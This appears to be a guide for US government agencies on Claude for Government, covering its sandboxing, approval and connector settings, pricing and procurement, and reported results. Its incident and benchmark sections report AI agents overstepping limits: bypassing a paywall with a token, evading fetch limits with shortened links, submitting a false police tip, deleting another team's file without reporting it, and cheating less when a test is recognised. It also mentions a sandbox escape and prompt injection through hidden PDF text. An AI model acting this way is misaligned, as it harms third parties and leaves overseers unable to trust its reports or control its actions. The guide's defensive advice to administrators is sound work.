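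Cowork has the strongest confinement. In Claude for Government, Claude Desktop runs all of Cowork's commands and code only inside a virtual machine, a second computer simulated in software. They can access the folders the user has attached, a scratch area, and some read-only reference material. A faulty command cannot delete the user's other files because the virtual machine has no access to them.

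Any changes Claude makes in an attached folder go straight to the original files on disk. If a lawyer attaches a folder of 400 exhibits and Claude renames them all, the old names are gone. Attaching individual files is safer, because Claude's commands can read those but not change them. For a large job, staff can attach a copy of the folder and compare it with the original afterwards.

The virtual machine confines only commands and code. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, its tool for opening web pages, and its connectors run in Claude Desktop, where the application's own checks limit them. For example, Cowork's file tools may read and write in any folder an administrator has put on the allowed list. An administrator who lists everyone's whole documents folder just to stop staff from attaching anything outside it also lets Claude read and write there.

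Confinement of this kind can also fail. In July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown how Cowork could get past its confinement and reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had partially mitigated the problem. An agency reviewing the product should ask how much of the problem remains.

### Weaker confinement for programmers, and none on Windows

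Programmers need Claude to use the compilers, test tools and settings already on their computers, and a separate virtual machine would lack most of these. Code sessions therefore run on the computer itself, with the user's permissions.

On a Mac or Linux computer, the operating system confines Claude's commands to a sandbox. A command can change files only in the session's folder, other folders the agency permits, and temporary locations. By default, it can read any file the user can open, including personnel files or saved passwords elsewhere on the disk. Administrators can prevent this with a setting called "Block reads outside workspace folders".

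Claude Desktop builds the sandbox from the agency's lists of allowed hosts and folders. Anthropic's defaults are restrictive enough to create one, but an agency that allows every host and every folder gets no sandbox. Linux computers also need two extra software packages, and commands can run unconfined if either is missing. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "limits Claude, not a user who chooses to loosen it", which users can do in their own settings.

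On Windows, Code sessions have no such sandbox. The application starts sessions only in permitted folders, and Claude's file tools stay inside those folders, but neither list limits what Claude's commands can read, change or contact. The agency therefore depends on its own security software, its network controls, and the permission mode each developer picks.

This is the most serious weakness in the product's controls, because an administrator who has filled in both lists could easily assume they protect every computer. An agency with Windows developers can have its administrators enforce approval for each command, and can give those developers accounts with few privileges. It can also leave Code switched off for Windows users, who would still have Cowork and its virtual machine for work on files.

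Claude can also type commands into the terminal panel of the Code tab, where they run outside any sandbox. By default, the application asks the user to approve each command. Administrators can also turn off Claude's terminal tools. Code sessions cannot connect to remote servers unless the agency allows specific hosts.

The command-line tool, still in early access, has its own setting for a command sandbox. Anthropic says the list of allowed hosts applies to the tool's commands while that setting is on. An agency should test this on each operating system it uses before relying on it.

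### Approvals and Auto mode

Claude Desktop asks for approval mainly when an action reaches beyond the confined area. By default it asks before each web search and before connector actions, and Cowork asks before it adds another folder. Claude Desktop does not ask before Cowork runs a command in the virtual machine or opens a page on an allowed site. This division seems sensible, since a person who has to approve fifty harmless commands a day will probably stop reading the prompts.

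Most prompts include an "Always allow" button, and a user who clicks it won't see that prompt again. Administrators can require approval every time for web searches, page fetches and commands, even if the user has clicked "Always allow".

Auto mode, labeled "Automatically approve" in Cowork, lets Claude continue without stopping for many of these approvals. It is off by default, and staff cannot switch to it unless an administrator allows it. The setting has no effect until Anthropic gives the agency access to the Claude Code section of the portal, which comes with early access to the command-line tool.

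Once an agency allows Auto mode, it becomes the default in recent versions for new Code sessions and new interactive sessions in the command-line tool, if the model supports it and no one has chosen another mode. A developer on a Windows computer could then have Claude running commands without a sandbox or routine prompts. An agency that wants Auto mode for a few experienced developers should therefore allow it for that group only.

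Cowork has no mode that bypasses permissions altogether. Anthropic documents such a mode for Code sessions and the command-line tool, so administrators should check its setting before giving staff either tool.

### What connectors may do

A connector's actions take effect in another system, such as a mailbox or a case database, where the virtual machine offers no protection. Each connector an administrator adds has a tool policy, which lists what the connector can do and lets the administrator switch each tool on or off. Claude can use only the tools that are on, and the user must approve every use. Users cannot turn on a tool that is off or skip the approval.

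For instance, an agency could let Claude search a case database but not close a case. The policy covers only the tools it lists, so if the database's supplier later adds a tool for deleting cases, each user controls that tool until an administrator lists it. Somebody therefore has to review the policy whenever the supplier updates the connector.

If an agency has allowed the Microsoft 365 connector to write, it asks for approval before every write action, such as sending mail, changing a calendar event or posting in Teams. No setting in Claude for Government removes that prompt. If hidden text in a PDF led Claude to draft an email to an outside address, the user would see a request to send a message they had not asked for. The prompt helps only if the user reads it. Administrators cannot set a policy for each of the connector's tools, and each user decides whether to keep approving read actions.

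An agency cannot turn off Auto mode for just one connector. If it allows Auto mode but worries about its case database, it has to switch off the database connector's riskier tools.

By default, staff cannot add their own connectors or plugins (packages of extra tools and instructions). Some of these run programs directly on the computer, outside both the virtual machine and the Code sandbox. An agency that allows them should review them as it would any other software.

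### Who sets the limits

Administrators choose these settings on the portal's Config page, for the tenant, an organization or a group of staff. If the levels differ, the most specific value applies for most settings, including lists, according to Anthropic. For example, if the tenant allows five websites and a bureau's organization owner enters a list of fifty, the list of fifty applies to the bureau. A few settings are limits that an organization can tighten but not loosen. If the tenant-wide idle timeout is 30 minutes, an organization can choose 15 but not 60.

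A tenant administrator who wants to keep the list of five websites unchanged has to lock the setting. Organization owners can then see the setting but cannot change it. A lock on the tenant's own page applies to everybody, so it would also prevent the agency from giving developers a longer list than it gives lawyers. To avoid this, the administrator can set and lock a separate list for each group.

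Anthropic's *Config at the tenant level* describes a preview that shows how a change would affect each organization before the administrator saves it. Another view shows which level each of a person's settings comes from. This is probably the quickest way to find out why someone lacks a feature or has one they shouldn't.

Most changes to Claude Desktop take effect only when the user restarts it, although administrators can set a deadline for restarting. The command-line tool checks for new settings when it starts and then every hour. Neither process is fast enough in an emergency. Anthropic warns that the switches for turning off whole applications "are not a security boundary", and advises administrators to deactivate the account of anyone they need to cut off from everything at once.

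### An agency with lawyers and developers

A regulatory agency might want Cowork for its lawyers and Code for its developers. Both teams belong to one organization, and the agency's directory already has a group for each.

The organization owner turns off Code in Claude Desktop for the whole organization, then turns it on for the developers' group. Cowork should work the same way for the lawyers, although Anthropic's instructions give only Code as an example. For the command-line tool, however, an "off" at a higher level overrides any "on" below it, so the owner has to leave that switch unset for the organization and turn it on for the developers.

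For the lawyers, the main choices concern folders and websites:

- The agency allows one folder for case work and nothing else. Staff keep original evidence outside it.
- It lists the courts' and regulators' websites by name. Claude Desktop ignores an entry as broad as "*.gov", so the agency has to list each domain, together with its subdomains.
- In the case database connector it turns on the search tool and turns off the tools that edit or delete.
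- Auto mode stays off.

These limits matter even for a lawyer who never asks for an agent, because an ordinary message can start a Cowork session when Cowork is switched on.

The developers get a different folder, on the local disk instead of a synchronized one, because Anthropic suggests this for work that creates many files. Their list of hosts includes the sites they download software packages from. The agency blocks reads outside the permitted folders for developers on Macs and Linux, and requires developers on Windows to approve each command.

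One employee, a lawyer who writes software for the legal department, belongs to both groups. Claude for Government applies only the settings of the group with the higher priority. If the lawyers' group ranks first, this employee gets Cowork but not Code. The agency can create a third group with both tools and rank it above the others.

That rule can also remove protections by accident. If the agency gives a high-ranking group such as "All managers" even one setting, like a different banner, managers who are also developers lose the developers' settings, including the locked ones. After each change to its groups, the agency should look up a few such people by name and check their settings.

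### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody had intended. They arose in Anthropic's tests and in its own staff's use of Claude, not in Claude for Government. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four kinds:

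- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. A Korean developers' forum noted this in its summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). These are only the cases Anthropic found, so an agency can't use them to estimate how often Claude would do this in a normal week. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on the tasks might have prevented some of the failures. But it acknowledges that people give Claude vague tasks every day, and says it therefore relies on several layers of defence,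 including training and automated classifiers.

The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude filled in the form as though it were a witness, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

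Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions did not mention forms. A person would probably have understood that they ruled out submitting a false murder tip, but Claude did not apply them that way.

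The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs only on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That criticism is fair, because detectives could have spent those weeks on a false lead if the spam filter had missed the tip.

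Another case became public on 25 October, when *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had taken election data from a Georgia state website during an internal project. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had requested an access token without being asked to and used it to get vote totals that the state normally charges for. Claude did not reach the voter registration system or any individual's records, according to Anthropic's statement in *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Georgia's secretary of state's office disputed part of this account, saying the information was available free on its public Data Hub (*Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data*, Tech Times UK, 2026).

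Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

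### What the incidents imply for an agency's settings

Agencies use Claude under tighter limits than Anthropic's testers did, and some of those limits are directly relevant to the October cases. When Claude opens a web page in Chat or Cowork, the application checks every redirect against the agency's list of allowed hosts, so a shortened link cannot lead Claude to an unlisted site. An agency that allows all hosts loses this protection.

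The list gives less protection against Claude submitting a false form, because it controls which sites Claude's commands can contact but not what they send. If an agency lists a website that accepts complaints or applications, it should consider requiring approval for each command or having Claude draft the text for a person to submit.

The Georgia case matters most for passwords and access keys. An agent that looks for a way around a restriction may use any credentials it finds, and by default a Code session can read every file the developer can. Blocking it from reading credential files and keeping keys out of project folders would leave fewer credentials for it to find. On Windows, only keeping keys out of project folders limits what Claude's commands can find.

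The Philadelphia case shows the limits of written instructions. An agency can tell Claude never to contact the public, but it should use a setting wherever one exists, because Claude may misinterpret an instruction. The ten-week delay is also a reason for the agency to have someone review its own record of Claude's tool use, since Anthropic cannot do that for an agency whose conversations it does not keep.

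### How often AI agents cheat

The October cases don't show how Claude compares with its rivals in this respect. The security company Gray Swan published a comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated.

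*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A Code session could do the same kind of damage on an agency's shared drive.

The table combines Gray Swan's own page with further results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

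| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude does well here, though it cheated about five times as often as the best OpenAI model. It cheated in 4.1% of runs, or roughly one in 24, which is too often for work that nobody checks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

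Tests may also make the newest models look better behaved than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it did in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying it was a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. But if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, it could misbehave more often in an office than its published score suggests.

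The difference between the two versions matters to agencies because Fable 5.1 is the model Anthropic announced for Claude for Government in September. An agency should check which version its staff are using before relying on the 4.1% figure. Gray Swan also tested the models without this product's sandbox and approval prompts. Those controls can stop Claude from deleting another team's file, but not from reporting that a program works when it doesn't. To catch false reports, developers need tests that Claude cannot edit and that someone else runs.

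## Prices, purchasing and spending limits

Longer tasks also cost more, because agencies now pay for Claude by usage. Anthropic measures usage in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. At each step of an agent's task, the model processes the earlier steps again, so sorting a folder of exhibits can use many times more tokens than answering one question about them. This mattered little to agencies on the $1 offer of August 2025 until the offer ended in October 2026.

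### From $1 to 40% off

The offer lasted longer than planned. Carahsoft's purchase sheet gave an end date of 10 August 2026, but by that month *OneGov IT*, GSA's public list of the programme's discounts, gave 30 September. On 17 September, Will reported a further extension to 31 October. GSA had announced a price of $1 per agency, but *OneGov IT* listed it as "$1 per User", which is probably where reporters found that wording.

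On 27 October, Anthropic replaced the $1 offer with a 40% discount for government buyers on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API, with no minimum spend. State, local, tribal and territorial governments, which were not eligible for the $1 offer, can also get the discount. It already applies to direct purchases from Anthropic and will extend to agencies that get Claude through a cloud provider in "the coming months".

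Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* that the discount runs for 27 months, until 31 January 2029, citing Nextgov/FCW's reading of a GSA website. Anthropic's announcement gives no end date for the discount.

GSA describes the discount as 40% off tokens, which is narrower than 40% off the product. The difference doesn't matter for Claude for Government, where agencies pay only for usage. Claude Enterprise, however, costs $20 per seat per month plus usage, with a minimum of 20 seats, so a customer owes at least $4,800 a year before usage. If GSA's wording is exact, the discount doesn't apply to the seat fee. The 20-seat minimum also seems to conflict with GSA's promise of no minimum purchase, unless Anthropic waives it for agencies. An office choosing Claude Enterprise should confirm both points in writing.

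For an agency that was paying $1, even the discounted price is a steep increase. Usage worth $200,000 at list prices now costs $120,000.

On 19 October, before the new price was public, the Department of Health and Human Services gave notice that it planned to keep Claude by awarding Anthropic a contract without competition, according to *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026). The department had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, then said after Trump's order that it would disable Claude. It now argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. The contract would be a stopgap until the department could hold a competition and choose several suppliers.

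Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. She also thought the listed needs described fairly general chatbot services, and that the trouble of switching doesn't normally justify skipping a competition. She is right about the list, since other companies sell the same things. The department's better argument was continuity, because it had less than two weeks before the $1 offer ended and could hardly have moved its staff to another tool in that time. But it had known for more than a year that the offer was temporary. Critics of the $1 deals had predicted this lock-in.

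### Prepaid usage and the hard cap

An agency buys Claude for Government in fixed increments of prepaid usage, with no per-seat fee and what Anthropic calls a "hard not-to-exceed cap". Staff draw down the balance as they work, and the agency buys another increment if it needs more. Anthropic asks agencies to contact its sales team for prices.

The July beta already had prepaid increments and a cap, but Anthropic also offered program offices "standard seats", or seat tiers they could define themselves. The portal still has seat tiers, but a seat is now a permission and no longer has a price.

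The cap matters because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials from spending, or committing the government to spend, more than Congress has made available. Agencies must report violations to the President and Congress. The official responsible can be disciplined, or prosecuted if the violation was knowing and wilful.

Ordinary usage billing makes it harder to comply with that law, because the agency learns what it owes only after its staff have used the service. If developers left several agents running over a weekend, an office could owe money it did not have. With a prepaid balance and a hard cap, the office knows its maximum bill when it places the order.

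Even with a spending cap, an agency must use money that Congress provided for the purpose and period of the purchase. Federal law also generally bars agencies from paying for services before receiving them, but there are exceptions, so the agency's lawyers need to confirm that it may prepay.

A spending cap also does not help an agency work out how much to buy. Wilkinson reports that, according to the analyst firm Gartner, usage-based costs are hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warned that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the bill.

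Claude for Government has tools for this second problem. Administrators can put a dollar limit on a seat tier and keep the more expensive models for the staff who need them. Automatic alerts warn administrators when the balance is running low.

### Two bureaus sharing one account

Anthropic's guide for administrators describes how several organizations can draw on one billing account, each under its own cap. Suppose a department spends $500,000 on usage for the fiscal year and shares it between two bureaus. At a 40% discount, that pays for about $833,000 of usage at list prices. All the figures in this example are invented.

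| Bureau | Cap | Spent by 1 July | Left under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Inspections | $200,000 | $110,000 | $90,000 |

The benefits bureau has reached its cap three months before the fiscal year ends. Its caseworkers can't draw any more from the account, which still holds $90,000, but the inspectors can carry on as before. The department's administrators could move $40,000 from the inspections cap to the benefits cap, or buy another increment if the department has the money. Otherwise the caseworkers go without Claude until October. The cap has protected the budget, but it may have stopped work halfway through a batch of claims, so somebody needs to act on the alerts well before the balance runs out.

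The inspectors' share is protected only because the two caps add up to the balance. If each bureau had a cap of $400,000, heavy use by the benefits bureau could leave the inspectors with as little as $100,000.

A shared account may also be the wrong choice if Congress funds the two bureaus separately, since one bureau's money could pay for the other's work. Anthropic suggests separate billing accounts when one group's usage must never reduce another group's balance.

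### The estimate of $1 billion saved

Anthropic's announcement says the new discounts amount to $1 billion in savings, but not over what period or how the figure was calculated. At 40% off, governments would save that much on purchases worth $2.5 billion at list prices, for which they would pay $1.5 billion.

If the estimate covers the full 27 months, governments would pay about $670 million a year. That averages $1.3 million for each of the roughly 500 government organizations that Anthropic counts as users. A large department could spend far more, and usage is growing, so the total is possible. But a small city will spend much less, and many federal agencies were recently paying $1. The estimate seems to depend on some very large buyers, or many new ones.

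It also assumes that governments would have bought just as much at full price. Suppose they would have bought only $1 billion worth. With the discount, they pay $1.5 billion, which is $500 million more, and get two and a half times the usage. That may be good value, but it doesn't save them $1 billion. A buyer of this size could probably also have negotiated some discount without GSA, so comparing with the list price probably overstates the savings.

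GSA's own savings figures raise the same doubt. In September, GSA credited OneGov with about $1.68 billion in savings, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees more access to AI tools. The AI savings work out at about $400 per employee. Since several of the AI companies were charging agencies a dollar or less, GSA presumably counted the list price of the licences, perhaps including licences for staff who never used them.

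### What the rivals charge

GSA's *Buy SI* lists the AI offers available on 25 November 2026. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term GSA now uses for AI.)

| Product | Price | Until | Eligible governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
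| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

The only Anthropic product on the list is Claude Enterprise, although the agreement also covers Claude for Government. An official who starts from this page could easily order Claude Enterprise, the product that lacks a FedRAMP authorization.

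OpenAI moved to usage-based pricing first, with a 27-month agreement that began on 1 October. Like Anthropic, it requires no minimum order. It also charges no platform fee, and its discount covers ChatGPT models in FedRAMP-authorized environments.

OpenAI offers the larger discount, but Claude may still cost less because the two companies have different list prices and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A task that costs $1.00 at Claude's list price costs an agency 60 cents after the discount. ChatGPT is cheaper only if the same task would cost less than $1.20 at OpenAI's list price. An agency can compare the costs by running both on a sample of its own work.

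Google has kept its flat price for Gemini. Its offer expired on 15 November, but two days later GSA's website showed a second extension, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Federal staff can therefore use Gemini all winter for 47 cents per agency, while their agency pays for every task they give Claude. This will probably push some simple work towards Gemini, but an agency that switches to save money could face a much higher bill in March.

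Agencies that buy from Anthropic or OpenAI know what their discount will be for more than two years, which makes planning easier. But the discount is a percentage off list prices, so agencies would pay more if either company raised them.

### California's contract and the reseller

California got a larger discount four months before the GSA agreement. PYMNTS reported the deal on 29 June in *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026), and Collins put the discount at 50% in *Newsom strikes Anthropic deal to get California government half price Claude AI* (2026).

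State bodies, cities and counties can order under the contract, which the California Department of Technology runs. The buyer first works out the size of its order with Anthropic, then lists the items it wants from the contract on a state form and sends it to the department, which decides who is eligible. For usage worth $100,000 at list prices, a Californian city would pay $50,000 under the state contract, at 50% off, and $60,000 under GSA's agreement. The state contract is therefore the better one to try first, if it includes the product the city needs.

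Governments elsewhere can buy from Anthropic directly or through Carahsoft. Besides the Multiple Award Schedule, Carahsoft sells Claude under NASPO ValuePoint and OMNIA Partners, cooperative contracts that let many public bodies buy under terms that have already been negotiated. Companies cannot buy Claude from Carahsoft, so a government contractor that wants Claude for Government must buy it from Anthropic.

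GSA wants OneGov to eventually rely less on resellers. It argues that agencies often pay different rates for identical products, and that dealing directly with manufacturers would give them all the same price. It expects resellers to remain useful for integration and engineering support.

Resellers' product descriptions also need checking. In April 2026, Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector* advertised Claude for Government with IL5 authorization, which Anthropic says the product does not have.

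### GSA's terms for AI contracts

On 6 March 2026, a week after removing Anthropic from the Schedule, GSA published draft standard contract terms that would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchasing. Suppliers would have had to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose". Their systems also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's own policies, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). These terms would have prevented Anthropic from keeping its limit on mass surveillance of Americans, except where the law already forbade the surveillance.

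The case for the draft, much like the Pentagon's but applied to civilian work, is that a company's private policy should not block an investigator who has lawful authority.

Contractors objected on practical grounds. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier follows every part of the clause, although it gets the AI under click-through terms it cannot negotiate. Such a company cannot stop another firm's model from refusing a request.

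GSA's revised draft of 17 June removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government could use the AI for the purposes set out in the contract or order, and only through the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. Under that wording, a supplier could apparently keep its usage limits as long as they did not block the work it had agreed to do.

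The June draft was stricter about bias. It required a contractor to ensure that the AI system was truthful and did not slant its answers towards "ideological dogma", whereas in March the contractor only had to make commercial efforts to do so. The government could test the system at any time, without notice and with undisclosed benchmarks. These rules could revive the argument about refusals. If Claude declined a politically sensitive request under Anthropic's policies, an agency might call the refusal biased, and the contractor could no longer defend itself by citing its efforts.

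Both drafts also required at least 30 days' notice before a supplier added or replaced a model. To deliver a new model as quickly as it delivered Fable 5.1, Anthropic would have to tell agencies about it weeks before the public launch. A ban on training models with government data should be easier to comply with if a service does not keep the text of requests.

In August the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a clearer scope and a phased timetable. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the bias rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

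GSA then issued the clause as a deviation from its existing purchasing regulations, without waiting for formal rulemaking, Will (2026) reported on 1 October in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set 19 October as the effective date, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

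The clause took effect eight days before Anthropic's new discount agreement. GSA announced that OpenAI's agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention them. An agency planning investigative work that might come near the limits in Anthropic's usage policy should therefore check the licence wording in its order and ask which document prevails if the two conflict.

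## How governments use Claude and what the reported results show

When Anthropic announced the new discount on 27 October, it said that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations use Claude. It also said that weekly active users of Claude for Government were up about eightfold since February, and that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. Constantin repeated the figures the next day and attributed them to the company. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked them.

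### Growth from an unknown starting point

Anthropic did not say how many people used Claude for Government in February or how many use it now, so eightfold growth could mean a rise from 1,000 weekly users to 8,000, or from 50,000 to 400,000.

President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic started counting after the order, the growth since February might be little more than agencies coming back. But nearly all of February's use came before the order, and an ordinary week that month would include staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The department had given its whole workforce Claude for Government in December, as FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported. Its staff lost access on the Monday after the order, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. If Anthropic used an ordinary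 February week, the growth is real, and the service had about eight times as many users in October as before the ban.

However, Anthropic published the figures before the $1 offer for federal agencies ended on 31 October, so they don't show how much agencies will use Claude now that agencies pay for every task.

The 20-fold figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define "usage". If it means tokens, an office that switched from chatting with Claude to giving it long tasks could multiply its usage without adding users. The starting point was also low. In October 2025 the $1 agreement was two months old, and HHS had not yet given Claude to its staff.

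The 500 organizations include users of every Claude product, so the number of agencies with Claude for Government must be smaller. A department with tens of thousands of staff presumably counts once, as does a town where three people are trying Claude. Some of the 500 are probably in California. State and local agencies there were already using Claude for internal work when the state announced its discount in June, according to *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* (Maxwell, 2026).

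### What agencies have decided since the release

HHS's plan to keep Claude without a competition is the clearest decision by a named agency since 30 September. The department's notice describes the need as continuing "the existing Claude deployment", so its staff evidently regained access to Claude after the ban. Alder notes that the notice alone doesn't identify which agreements the award would continue, but the December rollout makes Claude for Government a likely candidate.

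The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had already begun switching its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini after Trump's order. Even if HHS is happy with Claude, it could move more work to other models once it holds its planned competition.

No civilian agency appears to have publicly refused Claude for Government since the release, but agencies rarely announce decisions not to buy a product. Anthropic plans to offer agencies a dedicated programme to help them use Claude, similar to those it runs for companies.

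### The Utah pilot

Utah is the only government Anthropic named when describing what agencies have achieved with Claude. In early 2026, the state's Division of Technology Services gave Claude Code to 34 developers in 10 agencies for four weeks. The state surveyed the developers twice. Alan Fuller, the state's chief information officer, and Christian Napier, its director of AI, described the results in *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, an interview that Anthropic paid to publish on Axios.

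| When Utah asked | Answer | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the launch | Had a working setup within 30 minutes | 80% |
| Just after the launch | Had a first success, or "magic moment", within an hour | 77% |
| At the end | Thought Claude Code had saved them at least 20 hours | 71% |
| At the end | Thought it had saved them more than 40 hours | About 29% |

Almost nine in ten developers also felt their role was changing from carrying out tasks to directing them. Napier said the developers felt more confident about complex projects and found their work more satisfying. Utah's technology leaders recommended offering Claude Code to developers across the state government.

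GovTech's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah* reports that Napier also described the pilot at a conference of state technology officials. This account mostly matches the paid interview, although GovTech counts 11 agencies instead of 10.

The time savings are easy to overstate. Napier called the result a 25% saving, which is about 40 of the 160 hours a developer works in four weeks, but only 29% of the developers reported saving more than that. If each developer saved only the minimum for their answer, counting answers below 20 hours as zero, the average would be about 20 hours, or an eighth of their working time. The actual average of the answers was probably higher, but Utah does not appear to have published it.

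### What developers can tell from their own experience

Developers know roughly how long their work took with Claude, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without it. In 2025 the research organization METR tested how accurate such guesses are. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

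AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is not a reliable guide to how Claude Code performs in 2026. But the programmers misjudged their own work, and Utah's developers could have done the same.

Utah also did not compare the participants with similar developers who worked without Claude over the same four weeks. The participants may have picked tasks that suited the tool, or worked harder because their managers were watching. The pilot was too short to show how much time the state would later spend fixing code Claude wrote. Napier warned at the conference that it is easy to use these tools irresponsibly and "build really buggy solutions".

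The survey is better evidence of how long setup took and whether developers found Claude Code useful. Utah asked developers when they had just set up the tool, so they did not have to guess at the 30-minute figure. Most said they found it useful, which matters because staff will not keep using a tool they dislike.

Utah could have run a better test with little extra effort by choosing half the developers at random to start a month later, then comparing how much work each half finished and how many errors testers found in it.

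The pilot took place before Claude Code was added to Claude for Government on 7 July. Its results are therefore evidence about Anthropic's agent but not about the government service, which has its own sandbox, approval prompts and restricted list of websites.

### Studies that measured output

Microsoft measured output when it gave its engineers Claude Code and its own similar tool, GitHub Copilot CLI, in early 2026. According to a summary by the software vendor Larridin, researchers studied tens of thousands of engineers and counted merged pull requests, which are code changes that the team has accepted. Engineers who adopted the tools merged an estimated 24% more per day than they would have without them (95% confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain lasted through the roughly four months of the study.

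This makes Utah's result more believable. A developer who saves an eighth of their time can do about 14% more work in a month, which is close to the bottom of Microsoft's range. But Microsoft sells one of the two tools, and its engineers may work in very different conditions from a state agency's developers.

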